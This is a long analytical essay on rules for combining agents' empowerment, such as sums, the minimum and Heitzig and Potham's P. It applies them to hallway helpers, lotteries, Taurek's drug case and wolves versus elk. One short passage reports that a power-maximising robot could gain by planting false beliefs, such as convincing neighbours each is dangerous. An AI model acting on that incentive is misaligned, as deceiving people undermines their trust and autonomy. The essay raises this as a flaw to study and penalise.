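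Bystanders may also have no way to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined. The people affected rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the AI agent had done. According to the paper, the person who gives an agent permission is often not the person who needs a remedy. In the hallway, the user could tell the assistant to pull the box back, but has no reason to notice that it is in anyone's way.

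## Rules for combining empowerment and who wins under each

To account for both the user's and the bystander's empowerment, an assistant needs a rule for combining them. Yang and colleagues added up the bits in the hallway case, but another rule can give a different winner from the same figures.

### Four rules and two outcomes

Suppose an assistant can bring about either of two outcomes. In the first, A has 6 bits of empowerment and B has none, written (6, 0). In the second, each has 2 bits, written (2, 2). The table gives each outcome's score under four rules, where higher is better.

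| Rule | (6, 0) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of bits | 6 | 4 |
| Sum of option counts | 64 + 1 = 65 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 |
| P | −0.02 | 1 |

Both sums favour (6, 0), where A can bring about 64 outcomes and B only one. The minimum depends only on whoever has least, so it favours (2, 2). So does P, a rule that Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed for AI systems that serve many people at once. They later derived it from explicit requirements in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*:

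$$P = -\log_2 \sum_i 2^{-\xi I_i}$$

Here Iᵢ is person i's power in bits, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the rule protects people with little power. The table uses ξ = 1. Someone with I bits effectively has 2ᴵ options, and each person adds one divided by their number of options to the sum. For (6, 0) the sum is 1/64 + 1, and P is about −0.02. For (2, 2) it is 1/4 + 1/4, and P is 1. P depends mostly on the people with the least power because they add the most to the sum.

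Adding bits is the same as multiplying option counts, because log₂ a + log₂ b = log₂(ab). The sum of bits therefore ranks (6, 0) above (2, 2), because 64 × 1 is more than 4 × 4. It can also help the side with less, as it did when it gave the wing to B because A had six rooms of its own and B had only two. The minimum and P would also give the wing to B, while the sum of option counts is 14 either way. The sum of bits favours an equal split of a fixed number of options, but it doesn't depend on how a fixed number of bits is split, so it ranks (6, 0) and (3, 3) equally.

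### Power as the chance of reaching goals

The I in P is not quite empowerment. Heitzig and Potham start from the goals a person might have, where a goal is any set of states of the world that the person might want. For each goal they estimate C, the chance that the person would reach it by trying, reduced a little for every step of delay. A person's power is then

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{\text{goals}} C^{\zeta}$$

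The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests 2. With ζ = 2, a goal the person would reach half the time counts a quarter as much as one they would always reach. By this measure, someone who can reach any of k goals for certain and without delay has log₂ k bits, the same as their empowerment.

The two measures differ when outcomes are unreliable. A two-way switch that ends up in the wrong position one time in ten gives its user 0.53 bits of empowerment, but the user's power, I, is log₂(2 × 0.9²), or 0.70 bits. A lottery machine with eight equally likely prizes gives no empowerment, and I is log₂(8 × (1/8)²), or −3 bits. Power can be negative because an outcome left to chance scores lower than a single certain outcome.

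It also allows for people's mistakes, which can decide a conflict. Suppose A and B have two rooms each and the wing has six more. A always gets to the room it intends, but B is absent-minded and gets there 88% of the time with two rooms to choose from and 51% with eight. (These figures come from a standard model of imperfect choice in which B picks the intended room about 7.4 times as often as each other room.) B has 0.63 bits without the wing and 1.08 with it. P is 0.38 if A gets the wing and 0.04 if B does, so the wing goes to A, who already had more power. A rule that favours the weaker side can therefore still give the wing to the stronger side if the weaker side would gain too little from it.

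C also depends on what other people are likely to do, so it distinguishes the room where ten prisoners share a single key from the room that all ten can leave. If each prisoner is equally likely to want to leave or to stay, and one gets out at random when several try, a prisoner who tries succeeds about 20% of the time. Since he can always stay, this gives him log₂(1 + 0.2²), or 0.06 bits. In the other room, each prisoner has 1 bit. Total empowerment was 10 bits in both rooms because it took the other prisoners' behaviour as given and left out the chance that they want the same key.

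Both papers acknowledge that this dependence on expectations has a drawback. If false beliefs about one another would help people reach more of their goals, a robot that maximises their power has a reason to encourage those beliefs. For example, it might keep two neighbours from fighting over a field by convincing each that the other is dangerous. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people expect of one another and what the robot expects of them.

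### The requirements behind P

*A Fair Objective* derives P by listing properties that a rule should have and proving that only one kind of formula has them all. The table compares the four rules on the main properties.

| Requirement | Sum of bits | Sum of option counts | Minimum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds which amount makes no difference (anonymity) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The score rises whenever anyone gains | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
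| People whom a choice doesn't affect have no bearing on it (independence) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moving bits from someone with more to someone with less raises the score (inequality aversion) | No | No | Not always | Yes |
| Some losses are too great for any gain to one equally powerful person to outweigh (limited trade-off) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Independence lets a helper decide about A and B's door without finding out how much power everyone else has. The minimum doesn't satisfy independence. If the choice is whether B has 1 bit or 2, the minimum is higher with 2 when everyone else has more, but it is the same either way when some stranger has 0. Independence also has a drawback. Someone might think that B's loss matters more if it leaves B far behind everyone else, and a rule that satisfies independence can't take that into account.

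A further requirement is that the ranking of outcomes stay the same if every C shrinks by the same factor, as it would if everybody had to wait the same number of extra steps for every goal. Since I is a logarithm, this amounts to taking the same number of bits from each person. Together with the first three requirements in the table, this leaves only rules that add up nᵏ, log n, or −1/nᵏ, where n is a person's effective number of options and k is positive. With k = 1, the first is the sum of option counts. The second is the sum of bits, and the third ranks outcomes as P does with ξ = k. Three of the four rules in the table are therefore of these kinds, and they differ in how they treat inequality.

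Inequality aversion and limited trade-off each select the third kind. The paper also lists a less familiar requirement that would do so on its own, which is that adding a person with unlimited power should leave the score unchanged, because the aim is to prevent disempowerment. This rules out both sums, since an infinitely powerful person would make them infinite. A defender of joint empowerment would probably start by rejecting the requirement, on the grounds that one more flourishing person is a good thing.

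Inequality aversion alone doesn't settle the choice between (6, 0) and (2, 2), because it only compares outcomes with the same total, such as (6, 0) and (3, 3). P favours (6, 0) if ξ is below about 0.35 and (2, 2) if it is above. P ranks outcomes almost by their total bits when ξ is close to 0, and almost by the lowest individual value when ξ is very large. The requirements therefore leave a family of rules, and someone still has to choose ξ by deciding how much inequality is tolerable.

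Nobody has yet shown how P works in an actual conflict. In the 2025 paper's one experiment, a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way. Only one simulated person was present, so the robot never had to trade one person's power against another's. The later paper lists people's ability to affect one another's power as a subject it did not investigate.

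### Taking away a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 to protect what they call a person's last binary choice. They relate this to the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so each contributes a term of 1/2 to P's sum, which totals 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's term becomes 1. The other's term shrinks as their power grows but never reaches 0, so the sum stays above 1 and P is lower than before, however much power the second person gains.

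Gains to two other people can outweigh one person's loss of their last choice. If ξ = 1 and three people have 1 bit each, the terms add up to 1.5. When one falls to 0 bits and the others rise to 3, the sum is 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25. P rises from −0.58 to −0.32, so the change counts as an improvement under the rule. If the other two rose only to 2 bits, P would stay the same. A larger ξ strengthens the protection. *A Fair Objective* proves that up to 2^ξ − 1 people with 1 bit each can't outweigh the loss, however much they gain. That is one person at ξ = 1, three at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3. At any ξ, though, the gains of a large enough group can outweigh the loss.

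Whether other people's gains outweigh the loss of one person's last choice depends on how many of them there are and how much empowerment they already have. At ξ = 1, a person with 3 bits can reduce the sum by less than 1/8, so at least five such people must gain to outweigh the loss. If they have 10 bits each, more than 512 must gain, which makes it hard to sacrifice the weak for the benefit of the strong.

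The rule does not protect an agent from losing its choices to someone who has none. If A has 1 bit of empowerment and B has 0, a change that leaves A with 0 and B with 1.01 raises P slightly. A then loses its last choice to someone who ends up hardly better off than A was. The rule protects a minimum amount of choice for somebody, regardless of who that is.

Smaller losses take proportionally less to offset. Heitzig and Potham calculate that when everyone has many options, taking one from a person can be offset by giving two to someone with equally many, or five to someone with twice as many. For instance, if someone with 20 options loses one, a person with 40 would need five more, since four would fall just short.

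### When half is useless

In most cases P favours splitting a resource equally, including when each extra unit adds the same number of bits. But if power rises steeply enough with the size of a share, P favours giving everything to one person, even though it penalises inequality.

The clearest case is a territory that can support only one animal. Suppose the whole territory gives an animal 3 bits, while half of it gives 0 because the animal can't survive on it. Splitting the territory yields (0, 0), for which P is −1. Giving it all to one animal yields (3, 0), for which P is −log₂(1 + 1/8), or −0.17. P and both sums are higher with a single owner, but the minimum is 0 in both cases, so it ranks one animal surviving the same as both starving.

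If half the territory gave an animal at least 1 bit, P would always favour the split at ξ = 1, however many bits the whole gave a single owner. With 0.9 bits from each half, P would favour a single owner if the whole gave more than about 3.8 bits. A small change in what an animal needs to survive can therefore change the favoured outcome from equal shares to a single owner.

### Ties that no anonymous rule can break

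A rule that favours a single owner still has to choose which one. Suppose A and B have one room each, and a wing of seven more rooms can open to only one of them. The possible outcomes, in bits of empowerment, are (3, 0) and (0, 3). An anonymous rule uses only the number of people who have each amount of empowerment. One person has 3 bits and the other has none in either case, so the rule must give the two outcomes the same score.

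This proof doesn't use inequality, independence or ξ, so it covers every anonymous rule. The earlier finding that total empowerment gives no basis for choosing between two otherwise identical animals was one instance of it. Any reason to give the wing to A rather than B has to come from something other than the amounts of power.

A tiny difference would also break the tie. If the wing gave B 3.01 bits instead of 3, every anonymous rule whose score rises with anyone's gain would assign it to B, because (0, 3.01) scores higher than (0, 3), which scores the same as (3, 0). That hundredth of a bit would decide who gets seven rooms, and it might come only from how finely the modeller recorded B's position.

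The simulated chase came close to such a tie. Twelve steps ahead, either the prey would be alive with 8.29 bits or the predator would be alive with 9.29, and the loser would have 0. If we leave aside whether bits are comparable between species, the predator's survival scores a whole bit higher under the sum and about 0.002 bits higher under P at ξ = 1. The minimum is 0 in both cases.

Heitzig and Potham's robot wouldn't always act on a difference as small as a hundredth of a bit, because it chooses its actions partly at random. The odds in favour of the better of two actions are 2 to the power of β times the difference in their scores, where β sets how strictly the robot maximises. If the choice decides the outcome immediately and the model's other parameters equal 1, a robot with β = 5, the value in their experiment, would side with the predator 50.2% of the time and choose (2, 2) over (6,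 0) about 97% of the time. In an exact tie, it would choose either action with equal probability. Heitzig and Potham added the randomness to limit the damage from errors in the robot's model of the world and in the measure itself, not to make the robot fairer.

### Drawing lots

Many people think tossing a coin is the right way to break such a tie. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond used this intuition against a theorem by John Harsanyi. Harsanyi had argued that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, where utility measures how well someone does by their own preferences.

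Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe Diamond's example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Harsanyi assumed that a lottery between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either outcome. (Economists call this assumption independence, but it differs from the independence requirement behind P, which concerns unaffected people.) On that assumption, the toss is no better than giving the good to A, because it is equally good for A or B to have it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a fair chance.

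Epstein and Segal replaced the assumption with a requirement that an even lottery between two equally good outcomes be better than either when people disagree about which they want. Together with some standard conditions, this forces the welfare function to be quadratic. For two people whom the rule treats alike, it can take the form

$$W = \lambda\,(u_A^2 + u_B^2) + 2u_A u_B$$

where each u is a person's expected utility and λ lies between 0 and 1. If the good is worth 1 and λ is 0.5, giving it to A outright scores 0.5. A coin toss gives each person an expected 0.5 and scores 0.75.

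P also gives a lottery some value, but only until the draw. Before the draw, each person can certainly reach their own room and has a 50% chance of reaching each of the seven rooms in the wing. With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, each has log₂(1 + 7 × 0.5²), or 1.46 bits.

| Rule | Wing given to A | Before a fair draw | After the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of bits | 3 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Sum of option counts | 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
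| Minimum | 0 | 1.46 | 0 |
| P | −0.17 | 0.46 | −0.17 |

The minimum and P score a draw higher than an outright gift as long as nobody knows the result. Both sums score the gift higher, but the sum of bits does so only because ζ = 2 gives uncertain options so little weight. At ζ = 1.5, it would score the draw higher, by 3.59 to 3. Once the result is known, every rule scores it exactly as it would have scored the gift.

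Whether P gives a robot a reason to draw lots therefore depends on timing, because the robot compares actions by the states that follow them. If it decides and draws in a single step, the next state has a P of −0.17 whoever wins, the same as after a gift, and Diamond's objection applies. If at least one step passes between the decision and the draw, P is 0.46 during that step, so the lottery scores higher than a gift.

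This gives the robot some reason to delay the draw for a while, because over a fixed period each step of waiting scores better than a step with a known loser. It has no reason to delay forever, because C counts only what people will actually be able to reach, and a draw that never takes place leaves both with one room and a P of −1. If each step of delay reduces C by 1%, a draw more than about 40 steps away scores worse than a result. Heitzig and Potham describe a similar incentive when a person gives an irreversible command. The robot may ask for confirmation first, partly because carrying out the command ends the person's power to choose.

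### Whether to draw again

If a coin toss was fairer than giving the good to A, then after A wins it seems just as fair to ignore the result and toss again, and so on without end. Epstein and Segal answer that A and B no longer have equal claims after the first toss, because B has had a fair chance.

Epstein and Segal illustrate this with two people who share two units of money and one indivisible unit of health. Health is worth 10 to either of them, one unit of money is worth 2, and both units together are worth 3. The rule multiplies the two people's utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. But if the rule is applied afresh after the toss, it favours giving both units to the loser, which scores 10 × 3 = 30, over sharing the money, which scores 12 × 2 = 24. Before the toss, each person expects only 6.5 if the loser will get all the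 money, compared with 7 under the original plan. Epstein and Segal therefore adjust the weights after the toss so that the original plan still comes out best.

P includes no such adjustment. After A wins the draw, (3, 0) and (0, 3) still tie, so P gives the robot no reason to honour the result. A binding commitment to do so would solve this. *A Fair Objective* proves that a robot can do at least as well by committing itself in advance, but only when it serves one perfectly rational person, so there is no rival for it to favour later.

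Harsanyi also objected that a natural lottery has already given people different genes and histories, and he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer. By the same reasoning, the stronger of two joined pendulums or the more persistent butterfly has already won a draw. Epstein and Segal agree that another draw may be pointless once nature has given both sides an equal chance. But the lottery of birth favors the same side in every later contest, so a strong animal keeps winning, whereas a new coin toss for each territory would spread the wins.

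Drawing lots also makes it harder to cheat. Epstein and Segal recall an 1841 case in which a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck. At his trial, Judge Baldwin said the crew should have drawn lots, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. A draw still picks its winner arbitrarily, but it gives the loser a good reason to accept the result.

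### Taking turns

Two people who want the same bathroom usually take turns, and P gives turn-taking a high score because C includes goals that a person will reach later. Suppose A has the wing now, B will get it in ten steps, and each step of delay reduces C by 1%. B has 2.75 bits while it waits, and P is 1.87, compared with −0.17 if A keeps the wing permanently. If B has to wait 100 steps, B has 0.95 bits and P is 0.64. Plain empowerment changes more abruptly, from 0 bits for B if the horizon is shorter than the wait to 3 bits if the horizon includes B's turn.

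The order of the calculation matters when people's present power doesn't include their next turn. *A Fair Objective* first combines all the people at each moment and then combines the moments. On any day one person has 3 bits and the other has 0, so every day scores the same whether they alternate or A always has the wing. The paper's appendix describes the opposite order, which first works out each person's power over a lifetime and then combines the people. With ξ and the model's other exponents all equal to 1, the two arrangements still tie, but alternation wins at ξ = 2. The researchers give mainly practical reasons for their order and note that philosophers more often use the other one.

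Neither order takes the past into account. If A had the wing yesterday, most people would say it is B's turn, but the formula covers only the present moment onward, so A and B tie. To take turns fairly, a helper has to keep a record of past turns and give it weight.

Turn-taking also requires something that both sides can use and then give back. A wolf and an elk can't alternate between eating and escaping, and a farmer can't harvest maize that an elephant has already eaten. A lottery can at least give each side a chance in such cases.

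### Prior claims

Whose turn it is counts as a claim, and the philosopher John Broome thinks fairness is about claims. *Treating Broome Fairly* describes his view that fairness requires equal treatment of equal claims, and that people with equal claims who all get the same amount are treated perfectly fairly even if they all get nothing. On this view, bricking up the wing would be perfectly fair to A and B. It would still be a waste, and none of the four rules ranks (0, 0) above (3, 0), although the minimum ranks them equally.

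Broome regards a chance in a lottery as a partial substitute for a good when there is only one and it would be wrong to waste it. He argues that each person's chance should be proportional to the strength of their claim. If A's claim is twice as strong as B's, A should have a two-thirds chance of winning. Critics reply that it is almost impossible to measure the strength of a claim in numbers.

P can't support such a weighted draw. Before the draw, its score is 0.46 with even chances and 0.31 when A has two chances in three, so it ranks even chances higher whatever claim A has. This is because of anonymity, which excludes bad grounds for winning, such as strength, a head start or the label "A", but also excludes good ones, such as a promise or a missed turn.

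One remedy is to decide by claims first and use an anonymous rule to limit what those claims can justify. *A Fair Objective* mentions such a design, in which a robot helps the person it works for but may not take an action it expects to reduce people's combined power in the long run. This would suit the assistant in the hallway, whose user has some claim to its services but none to the bystander's freedom of movement. The assistant could still do some harm to the bystander if the user gained enough to keep P from falling.

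### One person against five

Under most rules, sides of unequal size don't tie, but some people think they should. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagined having a drug that could save either one man who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He said he would toss a coin to give all six the same chance to live.

People who say that one should save the greater number "other things being equal" mean to set aside special considerations such as friendship. They believe that five deaths are worse than one, and that we have a duty to prevent the worse outcome. Taurek finds this hard to reconcile with other things they believe. If he knew and liked David, he might well give him the whole dose, and few people would condemn him for it. Yet if the five deaths were so much worse, liking David would seem a poor excuse for allowing them. A defender of numbers can answer that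 a duty to save more people is real but can give way to friendship, as a promise can give way to an emergency.

Suppose that each person who gets the drug can bring about eight outcomes, and that the others die and have only one.

| Rule | Save David | Save the five |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of bits | 3 | 15 |
| Sum of option counts | 13 | 41 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| P | −2.36 | −0.70 |

Both sums and P favour saving the five. The minimum favours neither the five nor David, which matches Taurek's view, but for a bad reason, since it also doesn't favour saving David over letting all six die. A common repair is to compare the next-worst-off people whenever the worst-off are tied, and this version also favours saving the five.

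P is lower for Taurek's coin toss than for saving the five outright, even before the result is known. If death is one of the eight outcomes open to a living person, each of the six has 1.46 bits before the toss, like A and B before their draw, and P is −1.13, compared with −0.70 for saving the five. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that numbers matter but that one need not always save the greater number. A lottery that gave the five a five-in-six chance would let the numbers count and still leave David a chance, and its P of −0.76 is only about 0.06 bits lower than for saving the five.

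## Comparing and counting agents of different species

The six people in Taurek's example need the same drug and have much the same kind of life to lose, so few would doubt that 3 bits of empowerment for one of them are worth as much as 3 bits for another. A wolf and an elk have different bodies, senses and needs, so someone has to decide how to measure each animal's options, and which animals to count, before a rule can rank one against the other.

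### Bits that depend on the map

Klyubin and colleagues wanted empowerment values to be comparable even if an agent completely changed its body. In their survey, Salge and colleagues add that researchers can in principle use empowerment to compare different organisms. In their example, a simulated organism adapts over several generations, and a researcher then checks whether a new sensor has made it more empowered. One list of possible states can serve both ancestor and descendant because they live in the same simulation, but there is no ready-made list for a wolf and an elk.

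Suppose a modeller's map of a valley has eight places that an elk can reach and 16 that a wolf can reach, so the elk has 3 bits of empowerment and the wolf has 4. The modeller then divides each place on the elk's map into four, all of which the elk can reach at will. Nothing about the elk has changed, but it now has 32 outcomes and 5 bits, more than the wolf.

Dividing every outcome into m finer ones adds log₂ m bits to an animal's empowerment, however many outcomes it had before. Comparisons between two elk, or between the same elk before and after someone builds a fence, therefore give the same result on a coarse or fine map. Changes in the animals' total bits also stay the same as long as no animal dies. If a change halves the elk's places and doubles the wolf's, the elk loses 1 bit and the wolf gains 1, however finely each animal's map is divided.

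P is less robust, because the effect of a gain or loss depends on how much power the animal already has. At ξ = 1, each animal adds 1/(its number of options) to P's sum, and a larger sum lowers P. The table shows the effect of the same change on three maps of the elk's valley.

| Places on the elk's map | Increase in the sum from the elk's loss | Decrease from the wolf's gain | P favours |
|---|---|---|---|
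| 8 | 0.125 | 0.031 | The elk |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.031 | Neither |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 | The wolf |

Death also affects the sum of bits, because a dead animal has 0 bits on any map. With the 32-place map, the elk loses 5 bits instead of 3 by dying. If only one of the two animals can live, choosing by either P or the sum of bits means saving the animal with more bits, which is the elk on the finer map.

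The choice of sensor raises the same problem. A wolf learns a great deal by smell, and if its sensor also registers whether it has left its scent in a place, each place counts as two outcomes and the wolf has 5 bits instead of 4. Shah and colleagues list the sensor, the horizon and each agent's power budget among the settings that shape how a group behaves. They used one set of values for every agent in their flock, but wolves and elk would each need their own.

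Using the same sensor for every species is unfair. If a tracking collar records position only to the nearest 100 metres, a vole that spends its life inside one square has 0 bits of empowerment. It may be better to use each animal's own senses. Salge and colleagues expect natural selection to remove senses that give an animal no useful information, as when fish that live in permanent darkness lose their eyes. If they are right, an animal's senses detect differences that mattered to its ancestors' survival, which is a better reason for choosing a sensor than convenience. But they present this as a hypothesis without conclusive evidence, and using an animal's own senses requires facts that nobody has, such as how many smells a wolf can tell apart.

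Senses also affect whether an animal knows which options it has. Suppose one of two levers releases food, and a keeper picks which one at random each day. An animal that can smell which lever works has 1 bit of empowerment. For an animal that can't, each lever works half the time, so it has 0 bits. A modeller who starts from the true state of the levers would calculate 1 bit for both animals.

Measuring power by goals avoids only part of the difficulty. To make power comparable between people, Heitzig and Potham based their measure on the chance of reaching a goal, which lies between 0 and 1 for everyone. Nobody can outweigh everyone else by wanting something with unlimited intensity. But someone still has to list the goals. In 2025 they rejected a list that treats every single state as a goal, partly because the results would change as the model of the world became more detailed. *A Fair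 Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns of a similar distortion when a list divides some goals into more variants than others, and its appendix considers going back to single states to avoid a separate list. With either approach, a wolf could be rated more powerful than an elk because the wolf's list of goals is longer.

### Deciding without a common scale

Economists have had the same trouble comparing people. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a few mild conditions unless one person dictates the result. Sen (1999) explains in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that Arrow excluded comparisons of utility between people, as most economists did at the time.

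Without such comparisons, there are few ways to judge a change. We can call it an improvement if everybody gains, but this doesn't help when one animal eats another. We can also hold a vote, counting each animal as voting for whatever gives it more options. But a vote ignores how much each side has at stake, and it can produce a cycle in which every plan loses to another. Suppose three elk share six meadows. Plan X gives them 1, 2 and 3 meadows, plan Y gives them 2, 3 and 1, and plan Z gives them 3, 1 and 2. Two of the three elk do better under Y than under X, two do better under Z than under Y, and two do better under X than under Z. Sen says that majority rule tends to be inconsistent in this way whenever each voter cares only about their own share.

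Arrow's result still holds even if we know exactly how much each individual gains on its own private scale. But Sen reports that knowing who is better off than whom is enough to avoid it, even without knowing by how much. The minimum requires only that information, while the sum of bits requires comparing one animal's gain with another's loss, and P requires both kinds of comparison. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when both levels and differences are comparable, workable rules must still ignore a range of questions about distribution.

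A rough comparison is often enough. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, who surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if nobody can put their utilities on an exact scale. Similarly, if every elephant could use the whole conservation area around Tsavo, each would lose about five millionths of a bit to the beehive fences at Sagalla. All the elephants together would lose about 0.08 bits, while a family could lose 2 bits in a single raid. An elephant's bit would have to count about 25 times as much as a person's before the elephants' combined loss outweighed that of one family. This estimate treats a field of maize as no better for an elephant than the same area of dry bush, which is clearly wrong in a drought, but the factor of 25 leaves a lot of room for error.

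The comparison between a wolf and an elk is closer. If the wolf would gain 4 bits by eating and the elk would lose 3 by dying, the elk's loss outweighs the wolf's gain only if each of the elk's bits counts over a third more than each of the wolf's, which a rough comparison can't determine.

Sen also argues that what we compare need not be happiness. People who live with long-term deprivation may learn to want little, so their contentment hides what they lack. Freedom or opportunity may then be a better guide. This supports counting a captive wolf's options even if it seems satisfied with its enclosure, but it doesn't determine how many of an elk's options they are worth.

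### Scaling each species to its own maximum

A modeller can remove the effect of how finely the map is divided by dividing an animal's number of options by the most that its species can have. Suppose that an elk has 8 options, or 3 bits, and that an elk in ideal conditions has 64, or 6 bits. The first elk scores one eighth. If the modeller divides every place into four, it has 32 options out of 256, which is still one eighth. Dividing bits by bits doesn't remove the effect, because the elk's score would rise from 3/6, or 0.5, to 5/8, or 0.625.

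But the maximum, like the map, can be chosen in several ways. A wolf's maximum could be the widest range of options recorded for any wolf, the range of a typical healthy adult, or the range a wolf would have if people fed it and treated its injuries. A newborn elk calf scores low if the maximum is based on adult elk, but high if it is based on other newborns.

Scaling also assumes that the best life available to one species is as good as the best available to any other. Suppose an oyster can only open and close its shell. If it can do so freely, it has reached its maximum and outscores a wolf with nine tenths of a wolf's possible options. A rule that helps the worst off first would then help the wolf before the oyster. People who think that a wolf has more to lose than an oyster will reject this scale. Leaving the figures unscaled isn't neutral either, because it assumes that an animal matters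 more if it can bring about more outcomes.

### One wolf and twenty elk

Suppose these problems are solved and bits are comparable. A wolf with 4 bits needs to eat 20 elk, each with 3 bits, to survive the year. Either the elk die or the wolf starves. In the table, the dead have 0 bits and one option, and ξ = 1.

| Rule | The elk live | The wolf lives |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of bits | 60 | 4 |
| Sum of option counts | 161 | 36 |
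| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| P | −1.81 | −4.33 |

Every rule except the minimum favours the elk by a wide margin. The sum of bits would favour the wolf only if each bit of the wolf's empowerment counted more than 15 times as much as a bit of an elk's.

These totals treat all 20 elk as dying at once. If the wolf kills them at regular intervals, each loses half of that year on average, so the elk lose 30 bit-years in total and the wolf gains 4. Over a longer horizon, the elk's loss depends on how long they would otherwise have lived. Their loss would be as small as the wolf's gain only if they had about 24 days left on average. Wolves kill many old and weak elk, but most of those would probably have lived longer than that.

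Births can reverse the result more easily. When food is scarce, each elk that dies leaves grass that may allow another to survive. If 19 of the 20 dead elk are replaced in this way, the herd is one elk smaller than it would have been without the wolf. The elk's total is then 3 bits lower and the wolf adds 4, so the sum is 1 bit higher with the wolf. If only 18 are replaced, the elk's total is 6 bits lower and the sum is 2 bits lower with the wolf. Ecologists can't estimate replacement nearly that precisely in Yellowstone.

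A new calf doesn't restore a dead elk's options. But a rule that adds up the bits at each moment treats the calf as a full replacement, because the total depends only on how many animals there are and what they can do. If options matter because they belong to a particular animal, the wolf has still caused 20 losses, even if the herd never shrinks.

### Counting the small animals

Other animals are involved besides the wolf and the elk. Suppose a carcass feeds 1,000 beetles that would otherwise not exist, each with a tenth of a bit of empowerment. Together they have 100 bits, more than all 20 elk. But an elk that starves also feeds beetles, so the totals would depend mainly on when and where the elk die.

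Small animals make up most of any worldwide total. Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell (2021), in *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species*, estimated that there are roughly 50 billion wild birds, with wide uncertainty. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023) puts the number of soil animals such as mites and springtails at about 10 quintillion, or 500 for every ant.

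If eight billion people had 20 bits each, humanity would have 160 billion bits. Ants with a thousandth of a bit each would have 20 trillion, or 125 times as many. P would favour insects even more strongly than the sum of bits does, because it gives most weight to those with least power. When an ant goes from 1 bit to 2, P's sum falls by 1/4. A wolf with 4 bits can lower the sum by at most 1/16, however much power it gains. An inequality-averse rule protects the weak if it covers only people, but if it covered all species, it would direct nearly all help to the simplest creatures.

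Counting an ant colony as one agent would reduce the total, but the choice between a colony and its ants needs a reason, and so does leaving ants out altogether. Many people would say that ants count only if they are conscious. Measuring empowerment can't show whether they are, since a motorised pendulum has empowerment too, so the list of who counts has to be based on something other than empowerment.

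### When the number of agents changes

The rule has another problem when it determines how many agents there will be. Any agent with finite power adds a positive amount to the sum, so its arrival lowers P and its removal raises P. Only a newcomer with unlimited power would leave P unchanged. This follows from Heitzig and Potham's formula if the list of agents can change, though they don't draw this conclusion in either of their papers.

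For n agents with the same power I, the formula simplifies to

$$P = \xi I - \log_2 n$$

At ξ = 1, each doubling of the population lowers P by 1 bit, and everyone would need twice as many options to make up for it. If two people have 3 bits each and a third has 1 bit, P is 0.42. If the third person dies and the formula still counts them, with 0 bits, P falls to −0.32. If the formula drops them instead, P rises to 2. Under the second method, killing the least powerful person counts as a large improvement, and an empty world has the highest P.

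The wolf and elk example is just as sensitive to whether the dead are counted. With the dead counted, P was −1.81 if the elk lived and −4.33 if the wolf did. Without them, the figures are −1.32 and 4, so P is now higher if the wolf lives, because one animal with 4 bits scores higher than 20 with 3 bits each. The minimum, which was tied, is now also higher if the wolf lives. The sum of bits stays the same, because a dead animal adds nothing to it. But the sum has the opposite fault when populations can grow. It rises whenever another animal with any options appears, so it ranks five mice with 1 bit each above one wolf with 4.

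Heitzig and Potham avoid the worst of this problem by using a fixed set of people. On a natural reading, someone who dies stays in the sum with 0 bits, so killing people doesn't raise the total. In 2025 they acknowledged that questions about population ethics, and about who counts as human, might still arise in very large settings. *A Fair Objective* calls such questions likely. Its appendix also recommends P for thinking about the balance of power between generations, where a fixed list is hardest to maintain because each generation consists of different people.

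A fixed list could include everyone who might ever be born, assigning each person 0 bits until birth. But then creating a person with 3 bits would improve P as much as saving one who would otherwise die, so a helper would have a strong reason to increase the population. Taking an average instead of a sum removes the penalty for adding people with typical power, but the average still improves whenever someone with less than typical power disappears.

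### Weights for welfare

Research on animal welfare has gone further in comparing species. In *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), Bob Fischer and colleagues compare species by their welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst that an individual can feel at a given time. They estimate this range from evidence of traits that may indicate it, such as anxiety, play and flexible learning, and express it as a fraction of the human range. In 2023, Fischer's project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities published median estimates of about 0.5 for pigs, 0.33 for chickens and 0.07 for honeybees. These estimates were very uncertain, with a 90% range for chickens of 0.002 to 0.87.

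Like scaling by species, this approach measures an individual against the best and worst of its own kind. It also estimates how large one species' range is compared with another's, which scaled empowerment doesn't do. But that estimate compares feelings rather than options, so even if a chicken can feel a third as much as a person, losing half its options may not matter a third as much. A hen might feel much better in a small, safe yard than in a large field full of foxes.

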